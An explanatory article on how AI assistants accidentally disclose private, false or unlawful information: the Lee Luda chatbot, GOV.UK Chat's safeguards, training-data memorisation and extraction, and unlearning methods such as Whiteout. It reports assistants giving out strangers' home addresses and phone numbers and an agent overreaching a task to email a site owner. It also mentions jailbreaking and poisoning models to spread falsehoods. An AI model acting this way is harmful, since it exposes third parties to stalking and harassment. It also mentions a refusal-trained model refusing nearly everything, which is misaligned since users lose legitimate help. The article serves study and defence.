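# Accidental Disclosure of Private, False or Unlawful Information by AI Assistants, and the Guardrails Against It

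## What counts as accidental disclosure and how an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is a language model, a program that produces text by prediction, combined with instructions, search tools, stored memory, filters and the website or app where people use it. Businesses and governments use assistants to answer customers, search files and explain rules. Occasionally an assistant's answer contains a stranger's home address, a passage from a confidential email, bad legal guidance or a slur, even though nobody was trying to get one. Guardrails are the controls meant to stop such answers.

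The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda is an early case with unusually detailed official findings. The Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 in the persona of a 20-year-old student. The Korea Times (2021) reported that it drew more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80 per cent of them teenagers. Users then began to complain. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reported that Luda's answers contained names, addresses and bank account numbers. When a user asked about lesbians, Luda replied, "I hate them, they are creepy", and in another reply it called reserved seats for pregnant women "disgusting". Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the chatbot in January 2021, according to *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (The Guardian, 2021).

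The private details came from two of the company's older apps, Text At and Science of Love. People had uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, to Science of Love to find out whether the other person liked them. The Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The company also loaded 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a response database, from which Luda selected its replies. Each reply was therefore something a real person had once typed to someone else, and any address left in it was disclosed too. Scatter Lab said that its filter had erased real names but missed some depending on context, according to a news report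 in the AI Incident Database. The commission found that the company had neither deleted nor encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages.

In April 2021 the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, made up of a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million, according to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The violations included using messages beyond the purpose they were collected for, collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, and keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 of the messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 22 given names and 34 places identified down to the neighbourhood. None of the eight violations concerned any particular reply from Luda.

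The 600,000 are the users whose messages went into the system. The number whose details Luda repeated to strangers may be far smaller. The figure also excludes the people they were messaging, whose consent the company never obtained, as Kim points out. The commission's sanction comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, per user. In June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for users who had sued, and rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised identities well enough and that training a chatbot was scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded much more per person, between 100,000 and 400,000 won, and Scatter Lab appealed, as Lee reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025).

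### Private, false, unlawful and offensive output

Some of Luda's replies were private and others were offensive. Private output is information about an identifiable person, or an organisation's confidential material, that reaches someone who should not have it. Offensive output is abuse, slurs or sexual content that the user did not ask for.

An assistant's answer can also be false. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Britain's Government Digital Service saw a few hallucinations in its first trials of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about government guidance. Most followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions, according to the service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

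An assistant's output counts as unlawful if it tells a user to do something illegal, for instance by assuring an employer that it can skip a legally required notice period. It also counts if giving the answer itself breaks the law, as disclosing personal data can.

One answer may belong under several of these headings. Suppose someone asks an assistant about a local plumber, and the answer contains the plumber's real home address and a fraud conviction that never happened. The address is private, and the conviction is false and, in many countries, defamatory. It is still useful to separate the headings because each kind of disclosure needs a different check. Comparing the answer with a reliable source would expose the invented conviction but would not flag the address, which is correct. A list of forbidden words would catch neither. Such lists are weak even against abuse. Scatter Lab's chief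 executive, Kim Jong-yoon, conceded that keyword filtering could not prevent inappropriate conversations.

### What makes a failure accidental

A failure is accidental when neither the user nor the operator (the organisation that runs the assistant) intended the harmful result, even if they were careless. Scatter Lab, for example, chose to build a chatbot out of private messages and could have foreseen the outcome, but there is no sign that it wanted bank account numbers to appear in the chat. A campaigner at the Korean Progressive Network, a digital rights group, told Kim that the company did not seem to have intended to mishandle the data, and blamed missing rules and low awareness.

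Attacks, hacking and deliberate misuse fall outside the definition. For example, some of Luda's users traded advice on message boards about how to draw it into talk of sexual slavery, and they got the replies they wanted. *GOV.UK Chat*, the record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on the government's assistant, makes the same distinction. It lists jailbreaking, in which a user generally tries to push the assistant beyond its intended use, as a separate risk from inaccurate answers to ordinary questions.

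The two can share a cause. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen categories of threat to applications built on language models. Many need an attacker, but others can occur without one. These include documents being fetched for a person who has no right to read them, one user's material appearing in another user's session, and speculative answers being given to questions whose answers change over time.

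Accidental disclosure is harder to distinguish from deliberate misuse when a user simply asks for something harmful. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) recounts a test in which writers at the technology site Futurism gave Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them, in response to prompts as plain as a name followed by the word "address". The same prompt could come from someone sending a wedding invitation or from a stalker. Such a disclosure is best treated as accidental if the user asks an ordinary question and uses no trick, because the assistant released the address in normal operation. It becomes deliberate misuse once the user works around a refusal.

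### From the question to the context window

GOV.UK Chat is a convenient example for tracing how an assistant answers a question, because its makers have published how it works. The details below come mostly from DSIT and describe the version that up to 2,000 people could try in a four-week pilot in autumn 2025. In May 2026 the service announced that it was opening the assistant to all users of the GOV.UK app. Suppose a newly self-employed woman asks it when her tax return is due.

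Before a user types anything, the operator has written instructions, often called a system prompt, that accompany every question. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the instructions for GOV.UK Chat tell the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance and to write in GOV.UK style. They also tell it to ignore what it learned in training. But instructions are only more text in the model's input. They make answers that follow them much more likely, but they don't remove anything from the model. Operators can also write them badly or leave out a case.

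Her question then goes through an input filter, which checks for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and shows her the reason. A name or a description of an illness has no such pattern and gets through, while a harmless 16-digit reference number may be rejected because it looks like a bank card number. Another guardrail blocks inappropriate questions, and a routing step separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that the guidance can answer. A routing mistake gives a reasonable question the wrong kind of reply.

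The next step is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents relevant to the question. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. The operator removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000 pages, and software splits these into roughly 700,000 passages. The system then looks for passages close in meaning to the question. Retrieval can go wrong if a page of a supposedly safe type contains a personal detail, or if the search returns last year's rules or rules for somebody else's circumstances. In a company, where some files are open only to some staff, the system also needs permission trimming, which removes results that the person asking isn't allowed to open.

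The instructions, the conversation so far, the question and the retrieved passages go into the context window, the text available to the model while it writes an answer. Anything in the window can come out in the answer, including a passage that the operator meant only as background. Software faults can also put the wrong material there. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of memory shared between users and old context reused by mistake. In assistants that use tools, the model may request several searches in turn before it answers, and each adds text that nobody has reviewed.

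### Why a model predicts text and does not look up facts

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the context window and the answer so far. The program picks one, usually among the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If *c* stands for the context, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

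P(answer | *c*) = P(token 1 | *c*) × P(token 2 | *c*, token 1) × P(token 3 | *c*, tokens 1 and 2) × …

No term in that product represents whether the text is true. The probabilities come from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Those numbers hold a lot of factual information, but the facts are mixed together, without a source or date attached to each.

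In Britain, online tax returns are due by 31 January and paper returns by 31 October. Suppose the answer so far reads "You must send your return by 31", and the model gives "January" a probability of 0.85 and "October" 0.12 (invented figures). The likelier word is also correct for most people, which is why assistants are so often right. But if the woman files on paper, "January" gives her a deadline three months too late. If retrieval had put the page about paper returns into the context window, "October" would probably have become the likelier word. Retrieval helps by changing these probabilities, but the model can still depart from the page.

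A model can produce a phone number or date of birth that is correctly formatted but wrong. A database returns nothing when it has no entry for a person, but a model assigns probabilities to the next token even if the person's name appeared only once or twice in its training text, and the format of these details is easy to predict. It can also reproduce a real number that appeared often enough in that text, which is called memorisation.

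Models decline some requests, mostly because of refusal training. After the main training, developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, paired with suitable refusals, or they score its answers and reward it for declining. This further adjusts the model's internal numbers so that a refusal becomes the most likely reply to requests of that sort. The underlying information generally stays in the model. Because a refusal is a prediction like any other answer, the model can fail to refuse when it should, or refuse a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one. Refusal training also works best on requests that look harmful, which makes it less suited to preventing accidents. For example, someone may ask for a shop's phone number, which the model has no reason to refuse, and receive a private person's number instead.

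### From the draft to the screen and the log

GOV.UK Chat shows the user an answer only after it passes a language model's check for tone, language, quality and any advice it should not contain. DSIT expects this filter to be "very likely" to detect personal data that earlier checks missed, but gives no detection rate. A checking model also makes errors, and it may block a good answer. A wrong tax deadline in polite official prose is hard to catch unless the filter compares it with the source. If an assistant displays words as the model produces them, the user may read the harmful part before a filter reaches it.

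The answer appears with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them. The public guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat*, warns that AI tools can "confidently provide false information". In the early trials, the Government Digital Service found that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The same wrong date may therefore do more damage on an official site than on an unknown one.

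Finally, the system stores the question and answer for 12 months, and authorised staff can examine them. It also groups a signed-in user's exchanges into a conversation history, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*. Without logs, the operator may never learn that an answer was wrong. But logs also hold any personal details the input filter missed, so those details could leak from the logs too.

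### Privacy depends on the setting

Most of these controls need a way to tell what is private, and the information alone is not enough to decide. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity ties privacy to the setting in which someone shared the information. Each setting has norms about where information may go, and a flow that breaks them violates privacy. The theory describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it passes.

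A patient tells her doctor that she has epilepsy. The doctor may tell a neurologist who is treating her, since medical confidence covers both of them. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor violates her privacy. The fact, the patient and the sender are the same, but the recipient and the terms of sharing have changed. If the patient chose to tell her employer herself, that would not violate her privacy.

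The Korean commission reasoned about Luda in a similar way. Scatter Lab's privacy policies mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as consent. According to *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), the commission held that users had not thereby agreed to a service that could reveal their conversations to other people. Users had sent the messages to a partner and then submitted them to an app for analysis, and neither step made the messages suitable to show to a stranger on Facebook.

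This is a problem for software that checks only the text. A tax office's helpline number and a private person's mobile number can have the same format, and a user of GOV.UK Chat may need the helpline. To tell them apart, a guardrail needs information about where the number came from and who is asking.

Even with that knowledge, people may disagree about the norm. Soon after the Luda affair, a user of Kakao's map service found that looking up people who had posted restaurant reviews could reveal their homes, offices and children's schools. Kakao at first called the locations "open information for any other user to view", as Kim reported, and changed the service only after a government committee advised it to. Contextual integrity shows that the dispute was about the terms on which people had saved those places, but it does not determine whose view of the terms should prevail. Developers of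 assistants that search the web face the same dispute over every home address already on a public page.

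## Personal details from training data and the public web

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how to reach the coach of the local junior swimming team, and the answer contains her private mobile number. The number may have appeared in the model's training text often enough for the model to reproduce it, or the assistant may have searched the web while answering and copied the number from a page, such as the swimming club's. If the club takes that page down, live search will eventually stop finding the number, but a model that has memorised it can still give it out.

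### Memorised details

Researchers often measure memorisation with a definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023). A string from the training text is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the *k* tokens that came just before it and made to pick the likeliest next token at every step. Carlini and colleagues ran the test mainly on four open models from one family, the largest with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The share of extractable strings rose with repetition in the training text, model size and prompt length.

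Repetition matters because each time a passage comes up in training, the parameters are adjusted slightly to make it more likely. A single appearance usually has little lasting effect, since later text shifts the same parameters in other directions, but the effects of hundreds of appearances add up. Small gains per token greatly increase the chance of producing a whole phone number, because the probabilities multiply. For an 11-digit number with one token per digit, a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.5 produces the whole number about once in 2,000 tries. At 0.9 per digit, it does so 31 per cent of the time, and at 0.99, about 90 per cent.

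A bigger model can store more rare strings, while a small one relies more on general patterns. Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also make extraction easier because they narrow down the source. Thousands of different numbers follow the words "call me on", but only one follows a whole paragraph of the swimming club's newsletter. In the largest model, the extractable share rose from 33 per cent with 50 tokens of context to 65 per cent with 450. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so these shares are far higher than for training data in general. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

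*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed that deliberate extraction could recover thousands of training passages from ChatGPT, some containing personal details. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. If that figure held for a model with three billion parameters, it could store roughly 1.4 gigabytes, a tiny amount compared with its training text. A phone number that appears once on an obscure page is therefore unlikely to be stored.

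Ordinary users ask questions instead of typing in the 50 tokens that came before a phone number. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, tested this more realistic case on Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. They asked for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, using ten wordings for each kind of detail and telling the model not to search the internet. The model gave a precise birthday every time. The reported leakage rates were 58 per cent for email addresses and 54 per cent for home addresses, but these count answers that stayed consistent, and a model can consistently repeat an invented address. The birthday result is more reliable, though it concerns famous people whose birthdays are widely available online. For someone like the swimming coach, live search is probably the more likely source of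 a disclosure.

### Details joined together by live search

Much of what live search finds about private people comes from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Sherman explains that people-search brokers copy public records, link them to named people and post the results online, often charging a few dollars or less and rarely making a serious check on the buyer. Abusers have used these sites for decades to find and attack their victims.

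An assistant with web search can combine such pages in a single answer. Given the coach's name, it might run several searches and put all the results into its context window. One result could be a broker's list of six women with that name, each with an age and several addresses. The club's website gives her town, and the results of a local half-marathon give her age. Only one entry on the broker's list matches both the town and the age, so the most likely answer is the home address in that entry. No page the assistant read connected that address with the swimming club.

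In December 2025, Futurism tested Grok on 33 real people, and Grok gave the current home addresses of ten of them (Dupré, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*). It also gave seven addresses that had once been correct and four correct work addresses. In a dozen cases it returned the details of other people, often as a list of those with similar names. It refused outright once. (These counts add up to 34, so at least one answer falls into two categories.) Grok also frequently added unrequested details, including current phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives.

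Ten out of 33 is about 30 per cent, but the sample is small and Dupré doesn't explain how Futurism chose the names, so the rate for the general public could be quite different. Outdated addresses can also cause harm, because somebody with a grudge might go to one and confront the current occupant. Sherman points out that Futurism's screenshots show at least some of the home addresses attributed to a data broker, which suggests they came from live search more than memorisation.

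ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined comparable prompts in the same test. Those three and Meta AI also refused when Sherman, writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in January 2026, asked, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" This was a much easier test than Futurism's because the question named nobody, so the assistants had no address to give. When Sherman then asked where else he could find a home address, Gemini named four people-search sites and described several kinds of public record. ChatGPT mentioned people-search services in general terms, with more warnings, and listed ten by name when he asked for them.

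The results had changed again by May 2026. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked five assistants for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a real number that he had used for many years before moving to Australia, and then his old address. Both seem to have come from a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude all refused. Grok refused even when he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death, Perplexity refused however often he asked, and Claude still refused after he said he had once been given the number and had forgotten it. One journalist's test with one name doesn't show that Grok had become safe or that ChatGPT had become careless, but it suggests that any ranking of assistants on this point goes out of date within months, and that refusing one wording of a request is weak evidence that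 an assistant will refuse another.

Assistants can also disclose personal details when the user's request has nothing to do with a person. In early 2026, according to Ha and colleagues, Grok publicly revealed an adult performer's legal name and birth date. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks over many steps. The researchers gave agents simple tasks and simulated ordinary faults such as a missing file. In one run, an agent that could not download a dataset kept widening its search until it found the site owner's résumé, with an email address and links to other profiles. It then used a simulated email tool to ask the owner for the file. Of 2,000 runs with simulated faults, 1,297 included at least one action that the researchers rated as medium or high severity, but most of these had little to do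 with personal details. GPT-5, the main model tested, disclosed scraped data only 20 times in its runs.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong business

In June 2025, a traveller in the north of England asked the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp for a train company's helpline and got the mobile number of a man with no connection to the railways. The Guardian, which reported the case, found the number on the website of the man's company. Meta replied that the number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the train company's real one. It also said that it did not train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp.

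The shared digits are a clue to where the number came from, but not proof. The assistant may have memorised the man's number from his website and attached it to the wrong name. Or it may have started on the correct helpline number, gone wrong after five digits and arrived at a real person's number by chance. British numbers have 11 digits, so the remaining six allow a million combinations. If a tenth of those were in use (an invented figure), one wrong guess in ten would be somebody's number.

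In May 2026, Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported similar cases of people receiving streams of calls meant for someone else. Novak recounts that one of them, a software developer in Israel, began to get customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Guo also covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

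Whether an assistant gives out someone's phone number under the right name or the wrong one makes little difference to the person who gets the calls, but it changes which safeguard the developer needs. When Novak asked ChatGPT for his own number, the assistant could have recognised a request for a private person's details and declined. A rule about private people would not have caught the traveller's legitimate request for a helpline, but checking that the number appeared on the train company's own site would have helped. Novak's test also produced a mixture of the two cases when he asked for another number in California and ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

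### Cleaning and protecting the training data

The simplest protection against memorisation is deduplication, which means deleting repeated passages before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in models' output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Removing nine of the ten copies should therefore cut the risk by far more than 90%. But deduplication software looks for matching text, so if twenty websites each mention the coach's number in a different sentence, it may find no duplicates.

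Developers can also scrub the data, using software to find and delete names, phone numbers and addresses. Scrubbing misses details in unusual formats, as Scatter Lab's filter did with some of the names in Luda's messages, and it deletes helpline numbers along with private ones. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar et al., 2025) found that removing some people's details from the training data could lead a model to memorise other people's.

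Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The trainer limits how far any single record can move the parameters, and adds random noise to hide what remains of its effect. Write *M* for the training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

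P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

In words, adding or removing one record can change the chance of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1, about 7.4 when ε is 2, and about 22,000 when ε is 10, which is too loose a limit to guarantee much privacy. Suppose a model trained without the coach's record would have a one in a million chance of producing her number. With ε at 2, training on her record could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

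The guarantee covers a single record, though, and the coach may appear in several. For three records the factor becomes e^(3ε), which is about 403 when ε is 2, and it grows very quickly as records are added. The noise also makes the model worse. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google judged that private training at that point produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Ha and colleagues think developers of mainstream models are unlikely to adopt the method, because of its cost and the loss of accuracy.

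### Removal requests and unlearning

People who find their details in an answer usually want the developer to remove them, and some developers, including OpenAI, accept such requests. Retraining a large model without one person's details costs far too much. The developer can block the person's name instead, but that may also stop harmless answers about others who share it.

For details found through live search, a removal request has to go to whoever holds the page. Dozens of data brokers may hold the same record, and each can collect it again after deleting it. California's Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered brokers, which had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. But the law exempts publicly available information such as voter records, so an address can remain available even after every broker has complied.

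Unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the unwanted text, so each step makes the model less likely to produce it. Because the model stores many facts in overlapping sets of parameters, suppressing one can damage others. Researchers have also found that people can often recover supposedly forgotten information, sometimes just by rephrasing the question.

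Whiteout, the method that Ha and colleagues at the University of Chicago published in October 2026, overwrites the true detail with a false one. It starts from a request, say from the coach about her home address. Ha and colleagues assume that an outside body has already confirmed her identity and that the model really does give the address out. The developer then takes three steps:

1. Choose a false value. For an address, software combines a common house number and street name with a real city, and uses a postal address checker to confirm that no such address exists. This avoids sending anyone to a stranger's door. A false email address gets an invalid domain, and a false birthday is just another date.
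2. Have the model write about ten varied sentences that give the false value as fact. Because these are in the model's own style, training on them disturbs little else. If the model normally writes out its reasoning before answering, the examples need invented reasoning as well.
3. Continue ordinary training for a short time on those sentences.

The method works because a model's probabilities for competing answers cannot add up to more than 1. If training raises the probability of the false address to 0.99, the true one has at most 0.01 left. Ha and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that training on the false value lowers the probability of the true one without separately training the model to forget it. They also show why omitting that separate training is safer. The penalty for failing to learn a false address reaches a minimum once the model has learned it, but a reward for forgetting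 the true address has no limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. Training can therefore keep lowering that probability until the model breaks.

Ha and colleagues tested seven models on details about 21 public figures and 29 invented people, collecting 100 answers for each detail. Before treatment, the six open models withheld the true detail in between 0.1 and 11.8 per cent of answers. Afterwards they withheld it every time, even when the question described the person without naming them. Ten examples were enough for a detail that had appeared up to 1,000 times in the training data, and 100 were enough for one that had appeared 10,000 times. The researchers report that deliberate attempts to recover the true details failed. With 500 requests at once, scores on three general tests fell by at most 0.03 in the three models they tried.

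They compared Whiteout with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (a gentler form of unlearning), and training the model to refuse. The results for Llama 3.2 are below. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

| Method | True detail withheld | PIQA score | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Whiteout | 100% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
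| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 100% | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Training to refuse | 100% | 0.02 | 0.66 |

PIQA questions offer two choices, so guessing would score about 0.5. A score of 0.02 suggests that the model trained to refuse had begun refusing almost everything. The comparison is a little unfair to the alternatives, because developers normally use them with a set of ordinary examples that helps preserve the model's other abilities, and Ha and colleagues left that set out for every method.

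The evidence is also weaker for home addresses than for birthdays. Where the models had no stable address to leak, the researchers first trained them on an invented one. OpenAI's guardrails already blocked home addresses on GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model in the study, so the researchers tested four famous people's birthdays and the addresses of two public buildings instead. Treatment and testing cost about $0.14 per detail.

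Even if Whiteout works this well on private people, it does nothing about live search. Ha and colleagues assume that the detail has already been removed from the internet and public records, which is the hard part for most people. A new model trained on the same data would presumably need the treatment again. The treated model also gives false information about a real person by design. A wrong birthday rarely matters much, but someone trying to send help to the coach's house would get an address that doesn't exist, with no hint that anything was wrong. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so a developer there might have to justify the false details.

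People could also use the same technique to spread falsehoods deliberately. With five examples, Ha and colleagues trained two open models to give Salt Lake City as the location of the White House. OpenAI's training service rejected some of their examples about well-known people and buildings, but nobody can impose such a check on a model that people download and run themselves.

### Developers' written rules

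Developers also write rules for how their assistants should handle requests for personal information. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told models not to give out private or sensitive information about people even if it was available online. Models could give a public official's office number but not a personal one. An assistant that followed this rule would have refused to give Novak's old home address, even if it was in a public PDF.

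Later versions used broader terms. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating personal privacy. It is debatable whether ChatGPT's answer to Sherman's follow-up question counts as detailed instructions, since it described types of record and service and named brokers only on request. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), committed the company to protecting "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", which fits the person using the assistant better than the stranger they are asking about.

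The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance is organised around five values, including harm minimisation, so that models can use judgment where their instructions run out. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and material from tools. This matters here because a broker's page reaches the model through a search tool, and a private person's address on a public web page is a hard case. Zvi Mowshowitz's line-by-line review, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and fail to teach the model what to do in hard cases.

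xAI's rules left a gap. Its terms of service prohibited users from "violating a person's privacy", as Dupré reported, but the technical document for Grok did not list requests for personal information among the harmful requests that its filters were supposed to reject. The terms placed the duty on the user, and a user who types a name and the word "address" may never have read them.

A written rule describes what the developer intends, and OpenAI says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap by testing each company's models against its own published rules, with a model from the same company as judge. Anthropic's model complied in about 82 per cent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 per cent and Google's in 64 per cent. The tests used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced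 several times. The researchers also picked prompts to draw out a mixture of good and bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower. The judges made mistakes too, such as marking some models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule on emergencies called for generic advice. The scores cover all the rules together, so a company with a high score could still do badly on privacy.

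### Whether public information can still be private

Novak points out that every American city once distributed a book listing the phone numbers and addresses of nearly all its residents, and people found this normal. He thinks privacy is a social construct and that attitudes have changed. If he is right, it is hard to see what an assistant does wrong by repeating an address that anyone can look up. A refusal may also achieve little, since, as Sherman concedes, a determined person can find the same broker through a search engine.

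Sherman replies that the effort of finding records used to protect people. To get a paper record from a government office, a stalker had to know roughly where the victim lived, go there in person, complete the paperwork and perhaps wait. On a broker's website, a stalker anywhere in the country needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age. The phone book offered less protection than paper records did, but it covered only one area, people could pay to stay out of it, and it didn't list anyone's children or employer.

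The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record, most of which was already public in scattered courthouses and police stations. The court held that he still had a privacy interest in the compiled record, because finding the pieces separately took much more work. The decision was about what government agencies must release under the Freedom of Information Act, so it doesn't bind a company that runs an assistant, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. Dupré makes much the same point about Grok. Broker sites are crowded and hard to use, and Grok did the sorting and cross-checking for the user.

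Sherman's argument seems stronger for home addresses. The harm comes from someone turning up at the house, which becomes more likely as the address gets easier to find, even if it was never secret. The phone-book argument is stronger for details that people publish because they want to hear from others. When Gemini refused to give Novak's phone number, it offered two email addresses that he had put online himself, which seems about right. A similar rule would let an assistant give out a plumber's business number but not the plumber's home address. Many plumbers work from home, though, so their business address is also their home address.

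## Confidential files, emails and conversations within an assistant's reach

Employees ask a company's assistant about things that aren't on the public web, such as a supplier's contract or the notes of a meeting they missed, so the assistant has to search the company's own files and emails. Some of these files are open only to certain staff, and the company may want to keep AI away from some files altogether.

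### Searching an organisation's files

As with GOV.UK Chat, software splits the documents into passages before anyone asks a question. It converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It stores each embedding in an index with the passage's text, the document's name and, if the operator has configured the system properly, a list of the people and groups who may open the document.

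When an employee asks a question, the system converts it into an embedding too and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Permission trimming removes passages from documents this employee may not open. The system puts the best of the remaining passages, perhaps ten, into the context window, and the model writes its answer from them. The model takes no part in the permission check, so if a forbidden passage gets into the window, the model can quote it as readily as any other.

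Suppose that in 2019 a personnel manager at a firm of 400 people saved a spreadsheet of everyone's pay in a shared folder. Two colleagues couldn't open it, so she gave the whole company access and forgot about it. Nobody else noticed, because they had no reason to look in that folder. In 2026 a team leader asks the firm's new assistant, "How much should I budget for another project manager?" Few documents at the firm mention both project managers and money, and the closest match is a block of rows from the spreadsheet. The assistant names the firm's three project managers and says they earn £46,000, £51,000 and £58,000.

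Permission trimming worked as designed here. The permission list allows every employee, including the team leader, to open the file. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, applies the same rule by running each request with the permissions of the person who makes it. Without further rules, Copilot processes every document the user can open, however confidential, according to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*.

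Oversharing means giving more people access to a file than need it. The firm intended only the personnel department to see pay, but nobody had set the permission list to match. Until the firm began using the assistant, the difficulty of finding the file protected it, much as the effort of visiting a records office once protected people's addresses.

The proper fix is to find overshared files and correct their permissions, which can take a long time in an organisation with years of old sharing links. Meanwhile, companies can use Restricted Content Discovery, a feature of SharePoint (Microsoft's document storage for organisations), to hide whole sites from Copilot. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), published on the administrators' site Office 365 for IT Pros, recommends the feature for sites that hold confidential material. But an administrator has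 to know which sites those are, and in the example everyone had forgotten the spreadsheet.

### Checking permissions before or after the search

A system can apply a user's permissions before the search or after it. Suppose the team leader may open 5 per cent of the firm's passages, and the system fetches the 20 closest matches to her question before checking permissions. If her permissions are unrelated to the subject of the question, only one passage will remain on average, and the answer will probably be poor. If the system filters by permission first, all 20 passages come from documents she may open. Filtering first also keeps forbidden text from leaving the index. If the check comes later, the program briefly holds that text, and a badly placed logging step could record it.

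A later check can look up the document's current permissions, while a filter inside the index usually relies on a copy. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, which covers a service companies use to build their own assistants, explains that access depends on permission data collected during indexing. Suppose the personnel manager finds her mistake and restricts the spreadsheet at 9 a.m. If the index next refreshes its permissions at 2 a.m., the assistant can keep giving out salaries for another 17 hours. If it copies permissions only when it first indexes a document, the old ones may remain until somebody forces an update. Microsoft also offers a connection that queries SharePoint directly, which avoids the stale copy.

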